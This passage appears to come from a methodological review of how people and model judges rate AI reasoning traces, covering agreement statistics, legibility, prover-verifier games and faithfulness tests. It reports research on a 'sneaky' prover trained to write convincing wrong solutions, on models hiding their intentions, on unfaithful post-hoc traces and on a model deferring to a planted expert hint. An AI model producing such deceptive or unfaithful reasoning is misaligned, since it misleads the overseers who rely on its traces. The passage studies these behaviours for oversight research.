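Krippendorff's alpha compares every pair of ratings that a trace received, so it can include traces that only some raters saw, as long as each has at least two ratings. On an ordered scale, a 1 against a 5 counts as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. In the example above, the observed disagreement is 25%. Pooling all 40 labels gives 33 "concise" and 7 "not concise", so the expected disagreement is about 29.6%. Alpha is therefore about 0.16, close to kappa.

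He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of short descriptions of computer code, each of which three people had scored for conciseness from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.54 for Java and 0.50 for Python. All three raters gave the same score to 64% of the Java descriptions but only 43% of the Python ones. Since the alphas were similar, the Java scores were probably more bunched together. In another dataset, where nine students rated the readability of code, alpha was only 0.23. Reasoning traces are usually much longer than these texts and leave more room for disagreement.

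### What low agreement can mean

Vague questions are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In the study by Ozeki and colleagues, two annotators labelled each trace's style as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.29 for the model trained to reason. They had also noted whether each trace contained explicit logical expressions, appeals to everyday interpretation or signs of uncertainty. When the researchers rebuilt the labels from those notes, kappa rose to 0.48. The annotators had mostly seen the same things but disagreed on when a trace was "mixed" rather than "formal".

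The same change raised kappa only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the model without that training. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that its traces were themselves ambiguous, so better questions alone might not have helped.

A narrow question can produce much better agreement between raters. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) asked people only whether a model's final answer was consistent with its reasoning, and they agreed strongly with each other. This consistency is part of logical coherence, though the paper calls it "faithfulness".

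Another cause is that raters don't understand the task or don't apply the instructions. A test against expert answers can reveal this before the study begins. In the moral reasoning study, agreement on coherence was only fair, with an intraclass correlation of 0.395. This measure would be 1 if the raters' scores differed only by a fixed amount. The assistants had attended a training session, but nobody seems to have checked that they used the printed ranges.

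Raters who understand the question may still disagree because their tastes differ. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, raters scored submissions for several tasks, including matching an image to a clear target and writing a funny acronym. Reasonable people often disagree about how funny an acronym is. Taste can also affect ratings of conciseness, as when one reader wants the repeated check in the pens problem and another finds it tiresome. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that some items have more than one correct rating, because the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle.

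Having raters score some traces twice helps to tell these causes apart. If raters contradict their own earlier scores, the question is probably vague or they need training. If each rater is consistent but they differ from one another, the cause is more likely to be taste, and the researcher should report the spread of scores rather than train people until it disappears. Asking raters to mark the sentence that decided their score also helps, because it shows whether they noticed the same things.

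### Using a model as the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model instead. This can work well for narrow questions. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people and a panel of models labelled 100 observations. On whether a response was permissive, the two people agreed at a kappa of 0.68, and the panel agreed with them at 0.71 and 0.81. In the study of whether answers matched the reasoning, the model judge was only slightly stricter than the human majority.

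Results can depend heavily on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues had three small models judge the same answers as their students. When the models saw only the answer and had to reply at once, their average kappa with the students was 0.065. When they could first write up to 256 tokens of working, it was 0.481. Agreement was lower in the first test because the models couldn't do the mathematics without working it out, not because they used a different standard.

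The evidence on conciseness from He and colleagues is discouraging. They compared each human rater with the median score of the others, and several model judges with the human median. The table shows the resulting alphas for the code descriptions.

| Judge of conciseness | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.44 |
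| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| CodeVisionary (agents that negotiate a score) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SE-Jury (several judging strategies combined) | −0.19 | −0.24 |

A stronger model did not guarantee better agreement. The last two systems ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, yet one matched the human raters and the other did worse than chance. The three large models used prompts that other researchers had published for earlier judges, and they might do better with prompts written for them. All three also have newer successors. But nobody could have predicted these results from the models' general ability, so a researcher who wants a model to rate conciseness has to test it on conciseness.

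He and colleagues also explain why some model judges look better than people. If three people score a text 1, 3 and 5, a model that gives it a 3 matches the median exactly, while the people disagree widely. On the descriptions whose content people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters easily. But when the researchers put a human in the model's place and selected the descriptions on which the other two raters disagreed, that human beat the other two by a similar margin. Selecting items on which certain raters disagree makes almost any other rater look good by comparison.

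Statistical tests can now help decide whether a model can replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human in turn and supports replacement if the model does well enough against at least half of them, but it requires everyone to rate the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, swaps one for the model's rating and recalculates alpha. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, the test must show that alpha with the model included would stay above 0.56.

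They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, including judgements of irony, text summaries and images. Even with each model's best prompt, only 95 of 201 combinations passed, and the outcome depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because when people barely agree, even random ratings can pass. The two raters in the conciseness example had an alpha of 0.16, so they would have to improve their question first. A model can also pass without representing all the raters. In simulations, a model that matched the larger of two groups of raters usually passed, even though its ratings didn't reflect the smaller group's views.

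A model judge can agree well with people overall and still favour one kind of text. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the model judge gave outputs from GPT models an average of 3.85, against 3.52 from people, and outputs from Claude models 3.56, against 3.40. Because it raised GPT's average more, the gap between the two families grew from 0.12 in the human ratings to 0.29 in the judge's. A researcher who compares kinds of reasoning should therefore check the judge separately on each kind.

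The comparison is fair only if the model and the people see the same material. In the moral reasoning study, the model judge rated 180 trajectories and appeared to distinguish between the categories much better than the assistants did. On the 36 items where both had read the same text, its average scores for the three categories were 92.0, 64.7 and 60.4. But the model was given a label for the framework used at each step as well as the rule that switching frameworks should lower the score, while the assistants were given only the rule. On the other 54 items, because of a mix-up, the model had rated a different text from the assistants, sometimes one spliced together from two models' trajectories.

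Before using a model as a rater, a researcher can reasonably have at least three people rate about 100 traces from the study itself and check that they agree well enough for their ratings to be worth imitating. The researcher then gives the model the same text and instructions, compares its ratings with those of a held-out human rater on each criterion, and repeats the check whenever the model or prompt changes. Even after this check, neither a model nor a person can judge faithfulness from the text alone. A model is also a poor substitute for human raters when the question is how much people trust or enjoy a piece of reasoning, because the study is then measuring people's reactions.

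## Comparing kinds of reasoning by their ratings

In August 2025, Bhambri and colleagues published an experiment in which people rated four kinds of reasoning and the researchers trained smaller models on the same four kinds. People gave the lowest ratings to the kind that usually produced the most accurate models, and the researchers concluded that developers should not expect one text to serve both readers and model training. A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), covers the same ratings, and its latest version adds figures missing from the first account. The reporting still contains errors, several of which a reader can find with simple arithmetic.

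### Four versions of the same reasoning

The questions came from CoTemp QA, a dataset about which events in a person's life overlapped. One question was which position the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. Participants saw a list of dated facts about him, the question, the model's answer and one of these texts.

| Kind of text | Writer | Approximate length | Contents for the Collard question |
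|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | DeepSeek R1 | 320 words | Finds two overlapping roles, debates which one counts as a "position", and dismisses some entries as likely data errors |
| Summary | GPT-4o-mini | 80 words | Gives the dates of both roles and picks general secretary of his party |
| Post-hoc explanation | GPT-4o-mini | 200 words | Goes through the dates again and explains why party membership isn't a position |
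| Correct trace | A program | 40 words | Names the type of overlap ("during") and quotes the one relevant fact |

For the training data, the researchers kept only R1 traces that ended in the right answer. They had GPT-4o-mini summarize each trace in under 100 words and, separately, explain the answer. The program filled in a fixed template, so its traces are correct by design, but the reader has to compare the dates.

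A separate group of 25 participants rated each kind of text. All were recruited in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. Every group saw the same five questions, which were easy enough for lay readers to check, unlike much of the mathematics in other studies.

### What the raters answered

After each text, participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they answered three questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, also on a five-point scale. In these results from the companion paper, higher scores are better for the six statements and worse for the three workload questions.

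| Question, shortened | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped me understand why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
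| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The R1 traces came last on all six statements but still scored above the midpoint of 3 on each. Readers found them tiring but leaned towards agreeing that they made sense.

The first three statements are about legibility, and the fourth is closer to plausibility. The last two are the questionnaire's "faithfulness" items, but they aren't about faithfulness to the model. None of the six covers conciseness or step necessity.

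The raters may not have distinguished much between the statements either. The explanations' six scores all fall between 4.26 and 4.29. People are unlikely to find a text equally predictable, complete and factually accurate, so the scores probably reflect one overall impression.

Raters had reason to be more critical of the explanation for one of the five questions, because it contradicts the trace it was supposed to explain. The question concerned Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, a member of Canada's House of Commons. Based on the dates, the R1 trace lists Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate as positions he also held during that time, and the correct trace lists both too. The explanation excludes the Senate position on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers at once. The explanations still averaged slightly higher than the summaries for consistency with the facts, but that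 average covers all five questions, and raters may have marked this one down.

### How to read U = 176.5

Bhambri and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which depends only on which of two ratings is higher. Suppose each rater contributes one score, such as their average over the five questions. Pairing every R1 rater with every correct-trace rater gives 25 × 25 = 625 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the R1 rater gave the higher score, with a tie counting as half. For predictability, U was 176.5:

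176.5 / 625 ≈ 0.28

A randomly chosen R1 rating is therefore higher than a randomly chosen correct-trace rating about 28% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Counting how often the correct-trace rating is higher instead gives a U of 448.5 and 72%, so a reader has to check the averages to see which group did better. The gap is large, but the two groups' ratings overlapped.

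The same calculation makes the ranking of the other texts less clear. R1 ratings won about 26% of pairs against correct traces and 12% against summaries when people rated whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion. By this measure, summaries beat R1 traces more consistently than correct traces did, although correct traces had the higher average. The researchers tested R1 traces against each of the other kinds but never tested those kinds against each other, so only the averages support the claim that correct traces were the most interpretable.

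The p-value is the probability of a U at least this far from 312.5, half the number of pairs, if the groups did not really differ. With 25 people a side, U has a standard deviation of about 51.5 when there is no difference:

√(25 × 25 × 51 / 12) ≈ 51.5

A U of 176.5 is 2.6 standard deviations below 312.5, which gives a p-value of about .008. Bhambri and colleagues report .00022. Ties between raters would lower the calculated value, but probably not to .00022.

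### Errors in the reporting

The researchers made seven comparisons between R1 traces and correct traces. Making more comparisons makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons, giving about .007 here. The p-value for frustration was .01287, which is not significant unless the researchers had already multiplied it by seven. The U for that test is 176.5 in the main text and 102.5 in the appendix, and neither would normally produce that p-value. The appendix also gives a U of 102.2 for another test, although U can only be a whole number or end in .5.

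According to the appendix, the R1 traces were not significantly more mentally demanding than the summaries (p = .055) or the explanations (p = .21). This is odd, because the averages differ by more than 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The latest version of the companion paper omits the individual p-values, but Bhambri and colleagues describe them all as significant on their 2026 project page.

Both papers label the ratings as medians, but they look like means. Each participant answered the workload questions once, with a whole number, so a median would be a whole number or end in .5. A mean of 25 whole numbers would be a multiple of 0.04, so 4.65 can't be the mean of 25 answers. The three workload figures for R1 traces fit means of 26 answers, those for summaries fit 23, and those for explanations fit 24. The groups may have differed slightly in size, which would change the 28% by only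 a few points. No group size between 20 and 30 fits all three figures for the correct traces, so at least one of those may be a misprint.

The number of participants is also unclear. The introduction to the August paper gives 125 people in five groups of 25, while its methods section and the companion paper give 100 in four groups. The companion paper's examples of what participants saw include a fifth kind of text, a template filled in with the wrong facts. A fifth group may have rated these, but neither paper gives any such ratings. If the templates with wrong facts also scored 4.8, the correct ones were probably rated highly because of their tidy layout.

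These errors are a good reason not to rely on the exact p-values, but they do little to weaken the main result, because the R1 traces scored at least 0.8 points below every other kind on all six statements.

### Why the R1 traces scored lower

The study can't show which feature of the R1 traces readers disliked, because the four kinds differ in length, style and source at once. Readers may have minded the length, the changes of direction, or remarks such as "Wait a minute". Length is an obvious candidate, but testing it would require texts that differ in little else.

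The conversational style of the R1 traces is less likely to explain their low ratings, because the explanations sound much like them and still scored about 4.3. One explanation opens with "Okay, the user wants me to explain my reasoning", and another speculates about whether the user is satisfied. In the companion paper, the heading above these examples describes them as the output of models after fine-tuning, but the methods section describes R1's own traces and GPT-4o-mini's rewrites. If the heading is right, participants read something other than what the methods describe.

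Correct traces don't lead as clearly on workload as they do on the other ratings. They were rated the least mentally demanding, but summaries were rated as taking less effort (2.39 against 2.86) and causing less frustration (2.04 against 2.42), and explanations were also rated as taking less effort. One possible reason is that readers of a correct trace have to do the comparing themselves. The trace also uses labels such as "mix" for a type of overlap, which may mean little to someone who hasn't studied the dataset.

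A highly rated text also may not help readers catch a wrong answer. In a later study from the same group, Palod and colleagues found almost the same false trust with summaries (43.6%) as with traces (41.9%).

### What the texts taught other models

In the other half of the experiment, Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on each kind of text, paired with the correct answer. Two were Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and two were Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion. They used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing. Training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the smallest Llama gained the most. Correct traces did worse than either summaries or explanations.

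The researchers show these accuracies only in a chart. The companion paper gives exact figures for three other ways of training on the same dataset: with answers alone, with correct traces, and with templates containing the wrong facts.

| Model | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
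| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

For the two smaller models, training on incorrect reasoning traces worked better than training on correct ones. One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed by Haigazian University. After training on incorrect traces, the small Llama model cited an irrelevant job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered "the History Museum of Armenia". Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the models learned the layout of the traces rather than their meaning.

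The pattern does not hold everywhere. The larger Llama model did better with correct traces than with incorrect ones. Correct traces were also best for both small models on a dataset of real search queries, although they beat answers alone by only 0.3 points for the small Llama model. On a set of simple reading puzzles, both small models did best with answers alone.

Even on CoTemp QA, the results don't show that unreadable text is better for training. An R1 trace goes through the dates and explains why most of the alternatives fail, while a correct trace goes straight to the relevant fact. The R1 traces may have helped because they contain those comparisons, or because they give the model more text in which to work before answering. A fairer test would also train models on text that makes every comparison in clear, orderly sentences. If models learned as much from that text as from the R1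 traces, there would be little conflict between making traces readable and making them useful for training.

The 2026 study *When Internalization Fails* offers some reason to think that text meant for readers can be useful in training. Models in the study learned better from the text that a stronger model wrote after its reasoning than from generic summaries of equal length.

### Does useful reasoning have to be readable?

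Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve a model's performance and should produce explanations for users separately. There is a good practical case for this, since a model may need to try ten dates to find the right one, but the user needs only that date. If developers train a model to write traces that please readers, they may remove steps the model relies on. In the latest version of the companion paper, Bhambri and colleagues still want separate objectives or modules for explanations, but they also call for training methods that better balance performance and readability.

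The opposing argument is that people overseeing a model need reasoning they can follow. A separate explanation is a poor substitute because it can reach a different conclusion from the trace, as in the Chauveau example. Readability matters most when the model is more capable than its overseers, because they can't solve the problem themselves and compare answers.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, make this argument for overseers that are weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. They gave two weak models progressively longer parts of each trace and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem. A trace that skips essential steps scores badly on this test, even if it is concise.

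The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh of the 12 for this kind of usefulness, and across all the models accuracy had a weak negative correlation with usefulness (−0.39). However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both. DeepSeek R1, whose traces people had rated lowest in the earlier study, ranked third for usefulness. Weak models may need the long-winded detail that tires people. On mathematics and logic, traces that helped weak models finish a problem also tended to be ones they could check, though the link was weaker for questions that depended on facts.

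A readable trace can still be unfaithful, but low ratings from Prolific participants are a weak argument against keeping traces readable for auditors. An auditor may accept an hour of tedious reading if it reveals one bad assumption. A developer can show users a summary and keep the trace for auditors, so the main disagreement is about whether training should keep the trace readable even if that somewhat reduces accuracy.

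### Training models to write solutions people can check

OpenAI researchers had measured that loss of legibility a year before the ratings study. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later much of its writing became unintelligible. Human raters became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions.

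They then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, earned rewards for writing solutions that convinced the verifier. These had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier with the new solutions included, so it had to learn to catch subtler mistakes, and helpful solutions had to be easy to tell apart from skilful fakes.

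To find out whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 raters 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. As training progressed, raters judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from the original model, and more of them were correct. But the model got fewer problems right than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax". Raters also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month.

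Asking raters to judge correctness tested checkability better than asking whether they could follow each step, but the time limit made the test narrow. The instructions warned raters that they might not have time to read everything, which put any long solution at a disadvantage, even one that a patient reader could check easily.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax came from using the same text to solve the problem and explain the solution. They suggested letting one model work without having to be readable and training another to turn the result into a readable justification. The later ratings study recommended something similar. They also warned that training the working text itself could encourage a model to hide its intentions, so people concerned with oversight have reason to be careful about rewarding readability.

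In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried the two-model approach. They trained a solver for accuracy, then a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward for making the solution more convincing than average. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so there was almost no legibility tax. A single model trained for both got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that it might have done better if it could reason before writing its solution.

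They did not test the translations on people, though they noticed that the texts became shorter and more structured. They call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the solver, and 99.8% did. A faithful translation can still replace the solver's whole method with a neater one. A reader could then confirm that the answer is right but would learn nothing about how the solver found it.

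## Judging which steps mattered and whether the reasoning is faithful

Researchers who want to know how a model reached its answer often ask raters which steps mattered. A rater who knows the subject can judge which steps the argument needs, but finding out which steps changed the model's answer requires experiments on the model. Researchers can then check raters' guesses against the results.

### Measuring what a step did

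Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by its "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning. It compares the model's chance of reaching its original answer just before and just after it writes the step:

advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from before the step)

To estimate this, the researchers cut the trace off just before the step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how many completions end in the original answer. They then do the same from just after the step. In the geometry problem described earlier, the doubt about how the model had set up the problem had an advantage of 0. The doubt about point A raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. That is like going from 26 of 50 completions ending in the original answer to 47.

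Researchers can also count how many restarts end in the correct answer. If the original answer was wrong, a step that leads the model to that answer can raise the number of restarts that match it and lower the number that are correct. The count of matching answers is the relevant one for studying what led the model to its answer.

Fifty restarts give only a rough estimate. Du and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, one before-and-after comparison of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 392 restarts on each side. They therefore assume that the probability stays level for a stretch of text and then jumps, which lets them pool all the restarts from the stretches before and after a jump. They call a step "consequential" if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points and they can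 attribute it to that one step. When they split the restarts into halves, 97–99% of the steps they found with one half were confirmed by the other. The method is less reliable when the probability climbs gradually, because it may attribute a change that took several steps to just one.

Few steps meet this standard. About 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential when it solved mathematics problems without its reasoning mode, and about 0.5% were with reasoning mode on. Raters who mark half the steps in a trace as important must be using a different standard.

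In correct answers written without reasoning mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks were consequential more often than other kinds of step. Raters asked to make the trace concise would probably delete them. This would usually do no harm, since consequential steps are so rare, but raters might also delete a sentence that the correct answer depended on.

### Why a necessary step can have no effect

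Suppose the logical expression mentioned earlier is "(true or false) and true". The step that finds "true or false" to be true is necessary to the argument, but a strong model gets the right answer in all 50 restarts both before and after it, so the advantage is zero. Du and colleagues accept this result because the step gave them no new information about which answer the model would reach. The model might still have gone wrong if it had written a different step there, such as one finding "true or false" to be false.

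A formula in their appendix shows why predictable steps get so little credit:

advantage = (1 − p) × (Q − Q′)

Here p is the probability that the model would write this step anyway, Q is its chance of reaching the same answer after this step, and Q′ is its chance after writing something else. Suppose that in the pens problem the model writes "4 × 2 = 8" in 90% of continuations. It then answers 8 pounds 98% of the time, compared with 58% when it writes something else. Before the step, its chance of answering 8 pounds is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.94. The advantage is only 0.04, although writing this step instead of another raises the chance of that answer by 0.40. Du and colleagues did not measure Q′, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

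Measuring advantage is therefore a good way to find turning points but a poor way to find the steps a routine solution depends on. Deleting every step with no measured advantage would remove most of a correct proof.

A long run of steps without any effect can also mean that the model settled on its answer before writing them. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 forum posts in which people asked whether they had been in the wrong and other users strongly agreed that they had. When the researchers added a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert in 95 cases, up from 37 without the sentence. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

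In one of the responses with the added sentence, the model debates for several paragraphs whether a cruel joke was justified, then mentions the expert and sides with the author. The probability of that answer was close to 100% throughout. This trace would pass a common test of faithfulness, which checks whether a trace mentions the hint that changed the answer, even though most of the trace is deliberation that had no measurable effect on the answer.

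### Can models find the steps that mattered?

If a step's wording revealed its effect, a capable reader could estimate that effect without the restarts. Du and colleagues tested this with other models as readers. They gave four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and had them estimate the step's advantage. They also fine-tuned the same four models on the restart results and call the trained versions "critics".

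The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. If a judge ranks all the steps from most to least important, precision at any point in the list is the share of steps up to that point that were consequential. The score is roughly the average of the precision values at each consequential step. A random order scores about 0.02, because about 2% of the steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score less than 1, because the labels come from a limited number of restarts. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling by using half the restarts to predict labels made from the other half.

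| Ranking of the steps | Answers | Score on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | All | About 0.02 |
| Best judge without training | All | 0.065–0.080 |
| Trained critics | Wrong | 0.18–0.32 |
| Trained critics | Right | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | All | Roughly 0.5–0.65 |

The critics did well on wrong answers when they had to name only a few steps. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked highest, 55–72% were consequential, about the maximum possible given the noise. For right answers, 8–29% were consequential.

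Critics may have succeeded on wrong answers partly because they could score well just by flagging the last lines. In wrong responses, the step that states the final answer is often consequential, apparently because the model makes up an answer at the end instead of working towards it. Right answers have no such shortcut, and larger critics did hardly better than small ones overall, which suggests that the text contains little information about which steps mattered. All the traces came from small models solving mathematics problems, though the results for an 8-billion-parameter model resembled those for the 1.7-billion one.

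Du and colleagues tested models rather than people, and a mathematician may notice things that these judges missed. But the judges were given the correct answer, and the critics had been trained on thousands of labelled steps, which is more help than human raters usually get.

### Asking people which sentence mattered

Readers in Lim and colleagues' experiment often disagreed about which steps were key, but disagreement doesn't show who was right. For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave people a test with correct answers.

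The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 grade-school mathematics problems, and split the 30 traces into sentences. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. They switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases. Each question showed participants the trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

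In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts a different sentence about what to find first. Another option looks like the obvious choice because it restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting it had no effect, presumably because the model could still read the number in the question.

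Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They got 29% right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. A scientific or technical background didn't help, and neither did spending longer on a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives that percentage.

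Accuracy differed widely between the models: participants got 37.8% right on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B. Guessing would give about 25%, and 80 people would be unlikely to score as low as 20.9% by guessing, so the Qwen traces seem to have led readers to the wrong sentences. There were only about 25 questions per model, so a different selection might have changed the gap considerably.

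Levy and colleagues conclude that people misread how models use their own text. Their results support this for individual sentences, but they don't show that people can't tell what an answer depends on. The test was about the wording of the target sentence, and the models would probably have calculated that James runs 540 metres however they phrased it. A participant could therefore answer every question wrong and still know which multiplications the answer needs.

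Some correct options contain almost no information. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model works out a total of 64 dollars and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model would have gone straight to the total. Most participants instead chose the sentence that calculated the discounted price. This is good evidence that a model can respond to its own text in ways human readers would not expect. It also means that the test partly measured how well people could guess the effects of filler phrases.

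The method may exaggerate some of those effects. With randomness switched off, a model always chooses the most likely next word. If "Wait" and "Therefore" are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can switch the model's choice and count as a full change. Running the model 50 times with randomness on, with and without the sentence, would show whether the chance of "Wait" fell from 51% to 49% or from 100% to zero. The instructions called the correct sentence "crucial" to the target and explained this in terms of deletion, but the word may still have led people to look for the argument's main premise.

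A more useful test for people overseeing models would keep this design but ask raters which step, if deleted, would change the final answer, and would use problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. Until someone runs such a test, researchers who ask raters "Which step was most important?" should report the result as the raters' view of the argument.

### Labelling whole traces as faithful

Shen and colleagues had two annotators with expertise in language-model reasoning judge whether each trace as a whole was faithful. The annotators labelled 1,183 traces from four models, on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. They read the question, the trace and the final answer, chose "faithful", "unfaithful" or "uncertain", and briefly explained their choice.

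According to the instruction sheet, a trace with mistakes still counted as faithful if it truthfully represented the model's reasoning. A trace was unfaithful if the model had apparently settled on an answer and then justified it, or if the reasoning had gaps, contradictions or missing steps. (Anyone reusing the data should check the coding. On the instruction sheet 0 means unfaithful, but in the paper's formal definition and its published examples 1 means unfaithful.)

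The annotators' high kappas, from 0.81 to 0.97, were calculated after they had discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels, and dropped any case they couldn't settle. The kappas therefore show how well discussion produced a consensus. The first round of labels, before any discussion, would be the right data for measuring how often two people independently reach the same verdict.

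| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Shen and colleagues emphasize that correctness and faithfulness often diverge, with a correlation of only 0.29. Still, the annotators were more than twice as likely to call a trace unfaithful when its answer was wrong. The labels can't show whether this is because models describe their reasoning less accurately on questions they can't answer, or because people find fault more readily with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

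About 58% of the unfaithful labels were for gaps, contradictions and similar breaks in the reasoning, and the most common single fault was a skipped step. These are failures of logical coherence, and a trace with them can still be faithful. If a model answers the pens problem by multiplying 4 by 2 without working out where the 4 comes from, "4 × 2 = 8" accurately reports what the model did, even though the reasoning has a gap.

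The other labels depend on guessing what the model did before it wrote anything. One question asks for an ethnic group whose people love dancing. The trace goes through the options in turn and ends on a wrong one, about the Irish. The annotators called it unfaithful, giving the reason "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". Their suspicion is reasonable, but nothing in the text could confirm it.

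The label in another published example is harder to defend. The question is what "coma" originally stood for, and the model correctly answers that it didn't stand for anything. According to the trace, the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and kept that meaning in English, so it isn't an abbreviation. The annotators called this unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But the steps are consistent with one another, and the conclusion follows from the Greek origin.

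### How the labels compare with tests on the model

Shen and colleagues also compared the labels with several automatic methods. Some methods alter the trace, for example by deleting steps or adding mistakes, and check whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, they count the trace as probably unfaithful. In half of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the test that deletes steps agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. A language model that read the trace and judged its faithfulness agreed with them much better, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.67 on the logic and mathematics questions.

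The researchers take this high agreement as evidence that model judges are the best detectors of unfaithfulness. But the model judge read the same text as the annotators, and its prompt defined unfaithfulness in much the same way, so the agreement could simply mean that both noticed the same gaps. The tests that tamper with the trace at least examine how the model being evaluated behaves.

Those tests can be wrong too. The strong model in the true-or-false example would get the right answer whichever step someone deleted, so its trace would fail the test even if it accurately described what the model did. When a test and the annotators disagree, neither result is enough to determine whether the trace was faithful.

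The practical reason to label from the text is that users see one answer and one piece of reasoning, and can't restart the model 50 times. Shen and colleagues argue that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible signs, which can stand in for the unseen process. They leave it to future work to check whether those signs match what happens inside the model. Without that check, the labels show only which traces look unfaithful to two experts.

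The text can still provide evidence that a trace is unfaithful. If the bakery trace had arrived at nine bags and the model had then answered seven, something outside the written reasoning must have helped produce the seven. Smooth reasoning is not similar evidence that a trace is faithful. The bakery trace that the answer key produced has no gaps or contradictions, so annotators following these instructions would probably call it faithful even though it isn't.

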